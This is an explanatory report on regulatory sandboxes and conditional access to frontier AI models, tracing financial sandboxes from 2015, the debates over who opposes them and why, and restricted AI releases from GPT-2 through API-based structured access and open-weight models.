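# Regulatory sandboxes and conditional access for frontier AI: who resists them and why

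## What regulatory sandboxes and conditional access are

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited programme in which selected firms test a product under a regulator's supervision and receive advice, relief from some rules, or both. Financial regulators in Britain, Hong Kong, Singapore and a few other places opened the first ones in 2016, according to *Designing regulatory sandboxes* (2025), a summary from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG). Regulators have since used sandboxes in medicine, data protection and artificial intelligence (AI).

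Conditional access means making an AI model available only to users who meet stated conditions, or only after a stated step such as a review. Developers apply it mainly to frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A model that helps a hospital find security flaws in its computer network can also help an attacker break in, and the developer wants to serve only the hospital.

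A sandbox usually loosens rules for a few firms, while conditional access tightens the terms on which a product reaches its users, so the two tend to have different opponents. People protected by the relaxed rule may resist a sandbox, as may competitors who still have to obey the rule. Conditional access annoys people who would otherwise have had the product. But some sandboxes relax no rules, and a user who passes a developer's checks may get a model with fewer restrictions than the public gets.

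### Three sandbox designs

*Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* acknowledges that "sandbox" has no universally accepted definition. Firms get very different things from programmes that share the name. To see the differences, suppose a company of fifteen people has built a program that analyses photographs of diabetic patients' foot wounds and identifies for the nurse which patients need a surgeon that day. The program improves each time the company retrains it on new photographs, but the law requires a new approval for every changed version, and each approval takes months.

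In an advice-only sandbox, the regulator explains how the rule applies to the company, perhaps by telling it which changes are small enough to need no approval. The company must still follow the rule and can be fined for breaking it. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs a sandbox for medical AI that comes close to this design. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes its work with developers on which changes need approval, including plans that list permitted changes in advance. The sandbox's "real-world" tests used past or synthetic data and were kept separate from decisions about patients' care.

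Under protection from penalties, breaking the rule is still a breach, but the regulator agrees to withhold punishment or give the firm time to fix the problem. Utah gave the maker of a mental-health app for teenagers 30 days to correct any conversation that strayed into licensed therapy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*.

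A waiver goes further by exempting its holder from a named rule for a set period, usually in return for agreed safeguards. With a waiver, the wound-reading company could update its program every month without asking permission.

Some regulators offer all three tools together. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees British finance, lists guidance, waivers and "no enforcement action" letters in its *Regulatory Sandbox*, though it can waive only its own rules, not national law. Under Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), as amended in 2026, a firm can sign a "joint interpretation" agreement, which clarifies a law, or a "regulatory mitigation" agreement, which permits a use that a law would otherwise restrict. A mitigation agreement can also reduce fines or give the firm time to correct a breach.

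### A medical product goes through a sandbox

To apply to a sandbox that grants waivers, the wound-reading company names the rule it wants waived, explains who would benefit and attaches a test plan. The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* sets out a timetable in which the regulator screens an application within two to three weeks and a panel decides within another eight to twelve. A firm that fails the first screen gets no detailed feedback and cannot appeal. The Datasphere Initiative's profile *MHRA* (2026) reports that the MHRA's sandbox accepted only 4 of 36 applicants in its pilot and 7 of 51 in its second phase.

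Suppose the company is admitted and signs an agreement. The agreement covers the points that the Utah Department of Commerce's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* lists for real agreements: the scope of the test, which rule changes and how, what safeguards apply, what users must be told, and what the company must report. The test is limited to six clinics, 400 patients and six months. A nurse judges every wound before seeing the program's answer. In the fourth month, a retrained version starts to miss wounds on darker skin. The company reports the problem, the regulator orders it to restore the earlier version, and the test continues with an extra check.

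The company needs nine or ten months to reach the end of its test on the FCA's timings, assuming about four weeks of preparation. It then writes a final report, but it still has no right to sell the program. A successful test means only that the test ran as planned, according to the OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025), a manual from an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The regulator may prohibit the product, approve it under existing law, or approve it subject to changes in the product or the rules. ANZSOG adds another possibility, which is that the company applies again with an amended test. If the regulator approves the wound reader on condition that the company checks each new version on all skin tones, other firms will probably still face the existing rule, because in the OECD's experience sandboxes tend to change guidance more than regulation.

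### Three forms of conditional access

Shevlane (2022) set out the underlying idea in the academic paper *Structured Access*. A developer can let people use a model as a tool without giving them the files they would need to copy or alter it. This works best when the model runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can monitor use and later remove a capability. A developer has none of this control over an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list the powers a developer loses over each downloaded copy, including the power to monitor use, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model.

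Vetted access is conditional access in which the developer checks and approves each user or organisation first; companies often call it "trusted access". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) compares it with the "know your customer" checks that banks make against money laundering. The approved group can be small or large. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), in April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was admitting only about 40 organisations to its Mythos Preview model, while its rival OpenAI was adding tiers in which more verification unlocked more powerful capabilities.

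Limits on use let anyone use a model but block certain tasks. Developers usually enforce them with a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests, errors known as false positives. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, it diverted some high-risk questions about cybersecurity and biology to another of its models. A company manager told Axios that some legitimate security work might be diverted too (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026).

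In a pre-release review, a government or independent body tests a model before the developer releases it more widely. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts these testers' needs into access to the model, information about it, and time. A review can be voluntary, like the one in the White House order of June 2026. It becomes licensing when the law requires a firm to get official permission to release a model or to operate.

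### A frontier model goes from vetted access to general release

A hypothetical model called Harrier finds security flaws in software faster than any human team. Its developer keeps it on company servers and gives outside testers six weeks of access. The testers confirm that Harrier can also write working attacks.

Suppose a developer decides to give cyber defenders access to its model first. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a guide to this strategy, recommends setting a goal before choosing users. The developer therefore decides to focus on repairing widely used free software, then invites fifty organisations that maintain it. A bank's security team also asks to join. It must prove its identity, describe its work and sign terms like those in OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. OpenAI bars approved users from reselling access or building it into a product for outsiders, and by default it may keep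 records of their requests.

Three months later, with the worst flaws repaired, the developer opens Harrier to everyone behind a safety classifier. The classifier wrongly blocks a student's question about how a famous computer worm spread. The bank keeps the less restricted version. For most users, general release has replaced one condition on access with another. The developer can still close an account or withdraw a feature, but if it had published the weights, it could do neither for copies other people already had.

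### Who can lose, and what

Leading developers can lose control over a model's release date, and lose sales while it is delayed. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that they may also gain, since being a "trusted partner" of the US government may be worth money. A sandbox place matters more to smaller developers. Micro and small firms submitted 76% of the applications to the second phase of the MHRA's sandbox, and most were turned down. Open-weight developers face a harder problem because they cannot revoke access to a published model. If the law required revocable access for the strongest models, they would have to stop publishing them.

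Cloud hosts rent out computing power and often sell access to other companies' models. They can lose a product or have to vet its buyers. OpenAI lets customers reach its vetted programme through Amazon's Bedrock service, under separate terms. But it has warned that it may limit access through third-party platforms, where it sees less of who is asking and why, according to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*. A new condition can also break a working product for downstream customers, the people, firms and agencies that use a developer's model or build on it.

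Regulators have to assign scarce staff to sandboxes, and they risk their reputation if a test hurts someone. Established professions can lose work that a licence reserves for them. The Utah app, for example, did work close to that of licensed therapists. Consumer groups represent the patients and borrowers on whom firms test their products, who may lose a legal protection during the test.

Foreign governments worry that a decision made abroad could cut off a capability their hospitals or banks rely on. Granados Hernández, of the Center for European Policy Analysis, warns that access to American models could become a privilege that Washington grants or removes at will. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that limits on foreign access also shut out the AI safety institutes of allied countries, which could have helped test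 the models.

The losses fall into six kinds. Delay is the most obvious, though people dispute whether sandboxes slow firms down or speed them up. The FCA presents its sandbox as a way to reach the market sooner, which may be true for a firm that would otherwise face years of ordinary approvals. But a firm that could have sold its product immediately gains nothing by waiting to enter a sandbox.

Disclosure means handing commercial secrets to a regulator or a supplier. CIPL (2025), a policy centre, recommends robust protection for sensitive business information in sandboxes, and the FCA promises to keep proposals confidential unless the law requires otherwise. Loss of privacy concerns people and their conduct. It covers both the identity papers a user submits and the record of what that user then asks the model. A security researcher might be willing to submit identity papers but object to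 having their queries recorded.

Exclusion means not getting access that others have, and it need not reflect any doubt about the excluded party's honesty. Under the managed approach in *Asymmetry by Design*, a small business may not get access because it matters little to the security of others and has few staff to handle a dangerous tool safely.

Neither instrument removes liability. An FCA letter promising no enforcement action does not change a firm's liability to its consumers. The US bill for a federal sandbox would also preserve consumers' right to sue for damages, as Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development* explains. In vetted access, the contract can shift liability towards the user. OpenAI requires most approved customers to cover its costs when a third party makes a claim over use that breaks the programme's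 terms, and the usual limits on a customer's liability do not apply.

The terms of both instruments can be uncertain. Under the Utah Code, the state's AI office may end an agreement at any time and for any reason. European law is unclear about how fully its own requirements apply during a test, and *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) connects this gap to a risk of enforcement. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten access programmes that offer AI models or computing power to academic researchers. Nine stated who was eligible, but six gave no duration, and between five and seven did not say who was liable. The liability figure is rough because two AI-assisted readings of the same documents disagreed. Lavinda also reports that after waiting 18 days for her own university to say whether her team could use the seats it had won, she had received only a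 ticket number.

### Opposing an instrument and opposing its terms

Some opponents reject sandboxes or access conditions altogether. A patients' group, for example, may hold that no company should be exempt from a safety rule, whatever it promises in return. Other opponents accept the instrument but object to specific terms. Participants in the MHRA's sandbox praised the programme but complained about paperwork, while its technical experts thought that testing needed six to twelve months and that a six-month engagement was too short. RUSI finds reasonable arguments for giving different users different levels of access to the strongest models. Its objections concern who sets the levels, by what published criteria, and what users can do if they are refused access.

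People who oppose the terms of a scheme differ from people who reject the instrument itself in what change would end their objection. A shorter form, a published standard or a right of appeal would satisfy someone who opposes the terms, and a government or company can bargain over those. It cannot bargain in the same way with someone who rejects the instrument. Public statements make the two harder to distinguish, since an opponent who wants a scheme abandoned may find it more polite to criticise the details.

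The distinction nearly disappears when a rule requires developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model. For a company that hosts its own models, this is a term of access, but for an open-weight developer, which can't recall downloaded copies, it amounts to a ban on publishing the model. Redrafting the rule wouldn't help as long as it kept the withdrawal requirement.

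## Financial sandboxes and their first opponents, 2015 to 2020

The first financial sandbox was a response to a licensing problem. A start-up that wanted to sell computer-generated investment advice had to become an authorised firm before it could serve any customers, so it paid for a licence before it knew whether anyone wanted the product. In 2015 the British government's science office recommended a sandbox, and the Treasury asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) whether one was feasible. The FCA published its design that November.

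### How the FCA set up its sandbox

Start-ups without a licence could get a restricted one, with requirements scaled down to suit a small test, and have the restrictions lifted once they met the full standard. Firms that already had a licence worried more that the FCA would punish them later for trying something new. Its guidance, waivers and "no enforcement action" letters were meant to reassure them. In a test, an automated investment adviser, for example, could serve a limited number of people while a human adviser checked each recommendation before any money moved.

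To enter the sandbox, an applicant had to show that its product fell within financial services, differed significantly from what was already on sale and offered consumers an identifiable benefit. The applicant also had to have studied the rules that applied to it and to need the sandbox.

The FCA considered several ways to protect customers in a test, including admitting only people who gave informed consent, as in a clinical trial, and requiring each firm to cover every loss. It preferred to agree safeguards case by case, but acknowledged that customers could suffer if these were too weak. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* lists extra capital and simulated attacks on firms' computer systems among the safeguards used in the first two cohorts.

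To justify the scheme, the FCA cited evidence that regulatory uncertainty could lengthen the time to market by about a third and lower a company's valuation by about 15%. Both figures came from studies of medical technology and drugs, so they were weak evidence about finance. The FCA also wanted Britain to remain Europe's leading centre for financial technology, or "fintech".

The FCA opened applications to its sandbox on 9 May 2016 and planned two cohorts a year, JD Supra reported. Few people in Britain had an obvious reason to fight the scheme. The FCA licensed firms, policed their conduct and had a mandate to promote competition, so it could open a sandbox largely with powers it already held. It had to consult the regulator responsible for banks' soundness about firms they both supervised, but it took none of that regulator's powers. The firmest limit was European Union law, which the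 FCA could not waive.

### The idea spreads

By 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022, *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*). Governments hurried to copy the British model, partly to show that entrepreneurs were welcome (Allen, 2019, *Regulatory Sandboxes*).

Some sandboxes modelled on the original differed from it considerably. From December 2016, Australia let any firm that met published conditions test certain products without a licence. The firm had to notify the regulator but did not need its approval (Knight and Mitchell, *The Sandbox Paradox*).

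In March 2018, Arizona became the first American state to create a financial sandbox. The state's attorney general runs it, and it covers money transmission, consumer lending and investment advice. According to Entrepreneur, a firm could stay for up to two years and serve up to 10,000 customers before it had to apply for a formal licence. Entrepreneur lists Wyoming, Florida, Hawaii, Nevada, Utah and West Virginia among the states that followed.

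Arizona can relax its own rules but not federal ones, so a lender in its sandbox still has to answer to federal regulators, a weakness the British sandbox did not have. The obvious remedy was a national sandbox, but the states opposed it.

### Did the British sandbox help firms raise money?

Researchers have measured the FCA sandbox's effect on funding better than any of its other effects. In *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020), Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues followed British fintech firms from the start of 2014 to mid-2019, using a database of private investment deals. The FCA had accepted 118 firms in five cohorts by then, and the economists found 106 of them in the database. They excluded firms belonging to large companies, such as Lloyds and HSBC, and firms with missing details, which left 56 start-ups.

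A simple comparison with other fintech firms would have been misleading, because the FCA had picked firms it considered innovative. The economists therefore compared firms that had entered the sandbox with firms that would enter in a later cohort. Both groups passed the same selection, but the later entrants had not yet had the benefit of it. In simplified form, their main equation was:

log(1 + capital raised) = β × entered + firm effect + quarter effect + error

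"Entered" is 0 before a firm joins the sandbox and 1 afterwards. The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, and the quarter effect removes booms and slumps that affect all firms. The coefficient β is the change in a firm's fundraising after it enters, relative to firms still waiting to enter.

The economists interpret their estimate of β, about 0.15, as a 15% increase in capital raised over the following two years. On the average deal of $4.7 million, that is about $700,000. The chance that a firm raised any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, or about 50%, from a base of only 6.1%. Because firms raised nothing in most quarters, the 15% figure reflects firms raising money more often and possibly raising more each time.

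As a second test, the economists matched 54 firms in the sandbox with 158 fintech firms that never entered it, based on age, location, industry, stage of business and the chief executive's gender. The estimated gain was again about 15%.

Young firms gained more than old ones, and firms whose chief executive had a background in law or finance gained less. Sandbox firms also attracted more first-time investors and more money from the United States. Most of the gain came within two quarters of entry. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that the sandbox made distant investors more confident and that the FCA's case officers saved inexperienced founders some legal costs. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), adds that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and patented more than comparable firms.

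The comparison with later entrants is clever, but it leaves some doubt about cause. A firm may apply to the sandbox when it is nearly ready to launch, which is also when it looks for investors. The economists found no sign that entrants' fundraising was rising faster before they joined, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The study has no data on whether customers got better products or lost money. It also cannot show what happened to firms left outside the sandbox, because its method assumes that one firm's funding does not affect another's. The economists defend this assumption by pointing out that the deals they studied were tiny compared with the £3.8 billion of venture capital invested in Britain in 2016. But if an investor with £1 million for one payments start-up chose the firm in the sandbox over its rival, the rival's loss would make the sandbox firm's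 relative gain look larger. The study can't distinguish such diverted money from new money.

Hellmann and colleagues studied the same five cohorts and partly disagreed. To analyze fundraising, they paired 38 sandbox firms with 38 fast-growing start-ups founded in the same industry and year. The sandbox firms raised money in 17% of quarters, compared with 13% for the others. But they did no better after entering the sandbox than before, which suggests that the FCA selected stronger firms rather than making them stronger. The result held when Hellmann and colleagues compared sandbox firms only with later entrants, much as Cornelli and colleagues had.

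The two teams used different data and statistical controls, and both had small samples. Both found that sandbox firms raised money more often than similar firms outside the sandbox. It is still unclear whether the sandbox caused this.

Hellmann and colleagues also found that when a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more of the industry's other firms raised money after a year. This is the best evidence that a sandbox does not simply take business from other firms. But a firm that the FCA turned down can still lose its investors to a competitor that got in, even if the industry as a whole grows.

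### American regulators and consumer groups object

In July 2018 the US Treasury asked federal and state financial regulators to create a joint national sandbox and recommended that Congress step in if they failed, overriding state law if necessary. Allen notes that the Treasury gave little detail on how this would work.

The Treasury argued for a national sandbox because a firm that lends or transfers money across the United States may need a licence from almost every state, so relief from one state is of limited use. State regulators, however, saw a national sandbox as a way for federal officials to let a company serve a state's residents without obeying that state's laws.

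New York's Department of Financial Services objected the same day. "Toddlers play in sandboxes," said its head, Maria Vullo. "Adults play by the rules." She rejected the idea that innovation required companies to evade consumer protection laws.

Also in July 2018, a federal banking regulator announced that it would accept applications for national charters from fintech firms that took no deposits. New York sued, arguing that firms with such charters could escape the state's laws, including limits on interest rates, and that her department would lose the fees it collected from firms it supervised. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2021 because no firm had yet applied for a charter that would cause these losses. The department's concern for borrowers may have been sincere, but it also had its authority and part of its budget to defend.

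State attorneys general opposed a different federal plan, a sandbox proposed by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal consumer finance law. The CFPB does not license firms, so it offered protection from liability rather than a temporary licence like Arizona's. Under the final version of September 2019, a firm that kept to the terms of its approval would have a safe harbour for the approved product. A coalition of attorneys general led by New York's had argued that the CFPB had no authority to grant such sweeping immunity, and that doing so would obstruct states trying to protect their residents.

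Consumer groups sent the CFPB a joint letter in February 2019. Knight and Mitchell cite it for the argument that a firm with less to fear from the law will take bigger risks with its customers. They also report a wider fear that states would compete for firms by repeatedly loosening their sandboxes.

Supporters replied that customers would gain from cheaper products and easier access to credit and payments, and denied that a sandbox left them unprotected. Arizona and Utah required applicants to explain how they would protect customers if a test failed, and Arizona limited the size of transactions. These replies address the charge of weaker protection, although the strength of such safeguards depends on the officials who enforce them. They don't address the loss of state authority, because a national sandbox with excellent safeguards could still have overridden New York's law.

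Arizona's sandbox helps separate the two objections. The state's attorney general ran the programme and gained influence from it, while attorneys general elsewhere opposed a federal programme that threatened to reduce their influence. This pattern fits the view that officials were protecting their powers, but it does not prove it, because Arizona's attorney general was also a Republican and more sympathetic to deregulation than most of the opponents.

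The CFPB adopted its sandbox despite the opponents' objections. The bureau later lost interest, which left the states to take the lead, according to *How Regulatory Sandbox Programs Can Promote Technological Innovation and Consumer Welfare*, published by the free-market think tank CEI.

### Admission as a privilege

Some criticism came from people who generally favour lighter regulation. Hester Peirce, a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, worried in 2018 that regulators who ran a sandbox would become gatekeepers and slow innovation. Knight and Mitchell of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argue that a sandbox has to offer firms something valuable to attract them, and that whatever it offers gives them an advantage over competitors.

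Suppose two firms have built nearly identical apps for sending money abroad. One enters a sandbox and starts serving customers under a temporary licence, with a regulator to answer its legal questions. The other takes a year to get a full licence and pays a law firm for less certain answers. By the time the second firm opens, possibly with the better app, its rival has customers, a known name and investors who believe the regulator has checked it.

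A rule that admits only novel products makes this worse, because the second firm to have an idea can be rejected as not novel. Knight and Mitchell also doubt that regulators are good judges of what is innovative. Firms already in the sandbox have a reason to lobby for strict entry rules, since the advantage is worth more when fewer firms share it.

Knight and Mitchell recommend broad entry criteria, a right of appeal or at least a written reason for refusal, and prompt publication of what regulators learn, rather than an end to sandboxes. Utah counts it in an applicant's favour if a competitor is already in the sandbox. Australia's original scheme was the most open, because any firm that met the conditions could use it. Knight and Mitchell acknowledge that they had little data on whether the harm they describe was happening. The later finding that start-ups outside the sandboxes grew in number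 suggests that the harm was not large enough to discourage entry across whole industries.

### Hilary Allen's critique

Allen asked the more basic question of why a financial regulator should promote innovation at all. In her 2019 article, she argued that a regulator's job is to protect customers and the stability of the financial system, and that a new product may serve neither. She thought the best case for an American sandbox was as an experiment in regulation, from which officials might learn how to cope with new technology. She proposed that a committee of regulators choose the firms and that the law creating the sandbox expire unless Congress renewed it.

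She also proposed that the committee's decisions block enforcement by every state and federal financial regulator, because the relief would otherwise be worth little to a firm. New York objected to this feature most, but she accepted it despite being a leading critic of sandboxes.

Allen had become more sceptical by the time she wrote *Regulatory Sandboxes: One Decade On* (2025). She doubts that regulators learn as much as supporters claim. Only volunteers enter a sandbox, so officials don't observe firms that designed their products to comply from the start, or firms that insist the law doesn't apply to them. Officials may also want the firms they choose to succeed, and begin to see the market as those firms do. Allen calls this "cognitive capture", a form of regulatory capture that requires no bribe or favour.

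Her evidence includes a 2019 report by a United Nations adviser's office and a Cambridge research centre. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for it had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would take. The report also concluded that regulators could resolve most questions raised in sandbox tests without a live test, often through an office that only gives advice. The law professor Doug Sarro found that Canadian regulators kept crypto trading platforms on special terms long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. The regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled a familiar one or had already caused serious public harm.

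This is a strong argument against waiving rules when advice would be enough. It is weaker where the law forbids a product, because advice cannot make the test legal. Allen also objects that the funding studies provide no evidence about benefits to anyone except the participating firms. Hellmann and colleagues' work on start-ups outside the sandbox partly answers this objection, but researchers still lack comparable evidence about customers.

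### Three theories of who resists

The regulators, advocates and competitors in the disputes of 2018 to 2020 had very different amounts at stake. Economists have three well-known theories about which of them will organise and what they will ask for.

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot to lose organise more easily than large groups whose members each lose a little. If a rule costs ten firms £1 million each and saves two million customers £10 each, the customers gain twice as much in total as the firms lose. But each firm has good reason to spend £50,000 fighting the rule, while hardly any customer will spend an afternoon defending £10, especially as they would get the money anyway if others did the work.

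A sandbox gives large benefits to a few admitted firms and spreads small risks over many customers. Olson's theory therefore predicts weak resistance from the public and strong resistance from anyone who faces a large loss, such as a regulator losing its jurisdiction or a profession losing work reserved for its members. New York's reaction fits this prediction well. The consumer groups' letter fits it less easily because the groups spoke for a large and scattered public, although groups with permanent staff can object without recruiting every borrower.

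When a government imposes conditional access, a few developers bear most of the burden, while the whole public shares any gain in safety. The theory therefore predicts that developers will fight hard and that the public will do little to defend the rule. Among downstream customers, it predicts that a bank that has built its systems around one model will protest loudly if it loses access, while thousands of users who each meet an occasional false positive will complain without organising. It would be strong evidence against the theory if those users formed an effective lobby while the bank stayed silent.

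The economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit and use it to keep competitors out. His theory predicts that established firms will resist a sandbox that gives newcomers easy entry, and that firms already admitted will want it closed to later applicants. The British sandbox does not clearly support the first prediction, since it admitted both start-ups and firms tied to large banks.

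Stigler's theory predicts that leading developers will support expensive reviews or licensing for conditional access if smaller rivals and open-weight developers would find them harder to bear. It also predicts that customers with vetted access will prefer a short list of approved users, because a security company gains more from a powerful model that its competitors can't use. If leading developers consistently opposed rules that would hurt their rivals more than themselves, that would be evidence against the theory.

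Bruce Yandle's 1983 theory describes how groups with different motives can support the same regulation. He named it "bootleggers and Baptists" after American laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers wanted to keep the laws because they profited when their legal competitors had to shut. The alliance did not require the two groups to meet or like each other.

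Yandle's theory predicts that consumer groups will ally against a sandbox with licensed firms that would face new competition. The moral objection was easy to see in 2018 and 2019. Licensed lenders had a commercial motive to join it, but the most prominent opponents were officials and advocates, so the episode only weakly supports the theory. For conditional access, the likely partners are people worried about dangerous models and companies that would sell more if a rival's model became harder to get.

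A company seeking an advantage and the safety advocates allied with it are likely to disagree over details, because the advocates want a condition that reduces danger, while the company needs only one that burdens its competitors. If an amendment made a review useless for safety but kept it expensive for small developers, Yandle's theory predicts that the advocates would stop supporting the review but the company would not.

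## Restricted releases, licensing proposals and California's safety bill, 2019 to 2024

In 2019, no regulator decided who could try an AI product early, as one did in finance, so developers set the first conditions on access themselves. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write several fairly coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold the full model for fear of "malicious applications" and publish a much smaller one.

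### GPT-2 and the nine-month delay

OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. It released the 124-million-parameter version in February, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). The company worried that the model would be used for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. In February it gave no date for releasing the full model. It adopted the plan of releasing successively larger versions only in May, according to MIT Technology Review.

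Four research groups got the larger versions early, under non-commercial agreements or through a secure interface. They studied how readily people believed the model's text, how extremists might use the model, what biases it had and whether software could detect its output. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting partners once and then giving them several models on the same terms. Companies had adopted this idea for security customers by 2026.

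The EFF, an American digital rights group, objected most to how OpenAI had made the decision. A few journalists had tried the full model before the announcement, but academics who could have checked how dangerous it was had not. OpenAI had published a list of general risks without rigorously assessing them. It had also compared its decision to "responsible disclosure", in which a security researcher keeps a software flaw secret until the manufacturer fixes it. The EFF replied that fake news has no manufacturer to fix it, and that OpenAI had set no date for disclosure.

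Some critics, including François Chollet, who created a popular programming library for AI, called OpenAI's decision a publicity stunt, VentureBeat reported. In *OpenAI*, an essay in The Gradient addressed to the company, Hugh Zhang argued that secrecy is appropriate for technologies that destroy things but not for those that deceive people. He thought Photoshop had done little lasting harm because everyone knows that photographs can be faked. He would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that the public had never depended so much on social media for its facts.

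CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, noted that many machine-learning researchers criticised OpenAI's restricted release, while people who worked on AI policy mostly approved. The researchers had more to lose, since they built on published models and needed them to verify OpenAI's results.

Withholding GPT-2 did not stop others from replicating it. VentureBeat reported that by August OpenAI had spoken with five organisations that had done so. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers. Two students at Brown University did publish theirs, partly to prove that it could be done.

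When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. In a Cornell survey, people had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. But researchers had retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, and OpenAI's detector, which caught about 95% of the full model's output, was too unreliable to use alone.

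Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the delay mainly affected people with low or moderate skills, since a capable group could build its own copy. They also acknowledged that they couldn't see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. The lack of visible misuse therefore doesn't show whether the delay prevented harm or GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

### GPT-3 and access by application

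OpenAI never published the weights, or trained parameters, of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. From June 2020 customers could apply to use it through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to OpenAI's servers and receive the model's answer. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this approach: sales would pay for research, few organisations could afford to run so large a model themselves, and the company could respond to misuse by changing or ending access.

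A customer also had to pass an OpenAI review before its product went live. OpenAI asked who would use the product, how risky it was, how freely users could generate text and how the customer would deal with abuse. Academics applied through a separate programme, which had tens of thousands of applicants and very few places.

In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in the company. Microsoft could work directly with the code and the model, while everyone else could use GPT-3 only through the API. The Gradient's *AI Democratization in the Era of GPT-3* described the license as a sign that very large models were concentrating AI in a few companies, where outside researchers couldn't replicate the results. EleutherAI, a volunteer group Leahy helped found, set out to build an open equivalent, as VentureBeat reported, and published several smaller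 models.

OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list in November 2021, after 17 months, for developers in supported countries, crediting better safeguards. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company reported that it had stopped hundreds of people who were misusing GPT-3 in ways it had often not expected. It had prepared for political disinformation but also found role-play of racist fantasies and spam for dubious medical products. It had limited the length of answers to hinder propaganda, then found in a pilot that the limits had little effect on violations.

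This is better evidence for monitoring customers than for screening them. OpenAI had guessed wrong about what to look for, and it could correct the mistake because the model was still on its own servers. But the evidence comes from a company that also earned money by keeping the model there. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a comparison of leading developers, attributes their release decisions both to business strategy and to their views of a model's risks. OpenAI had both reasons to keep the model on its servers, so it is hard to say how much each mattered.

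### Structured access and the spread of open weights

Shevlane argued that a developer must both restrict how people use a model and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or copying it. GPT-2's staged release ended with OpenAI publishing the weights, after which it could do neither. OpenAI could do both with GPT-3, which it offered through an API. For instance, it banned targeted political advertising and could close the account of a customer who broke the rule.

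His case for hosting models rests on the Collingridge dilemma, which is that by the time people understand what a technology does to society, it may be too late to reverse it. Hosting keeps the decision to release a model reversible. Microsoft and OpenAI later cut off state-linked hackers who had been using OpenAI's models, and OpenAI (2024) argued that it could not have done so if the hackers had been running their own copies.

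Bucknall and Trager warn in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* that safety researchers may not get enough access to closed models to do their work. Shevlane, in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, proposed giving them special logins and versions of a model from partway through its training. He also suggested letting a neutral third party decide which uses to permit. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had similarly proposed that a neutral board choose who gets a model early, so that auditors wouldn't fear losing access after an unflattering report. OpenAI itself decided who got its models early and which uses to permit.

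Structured access only works if the weights stay private. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and considers restrictions unreliable once approved users can download a model. In 2022, someone leaked the image generator Stable Diffusion 12 days after its developer began offering it as a hosted service. Meta shared its LLaMA language model with researchers case by case in early 2023, and the weights were on the public internet a week later, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023).

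Open publication weakened the argument more than leaks did. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download and, with few exceptions, use commercially. If an open model can do almost everything that a restricted one can, a malicious user whom OpenAI rejects will download the open one. The restriction still delays misuse in proportion to the gap in capability between the two models, but that gap has since shrunk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the open-weight model OpenAI published in August 2025 scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of hazardous biological knowledge.

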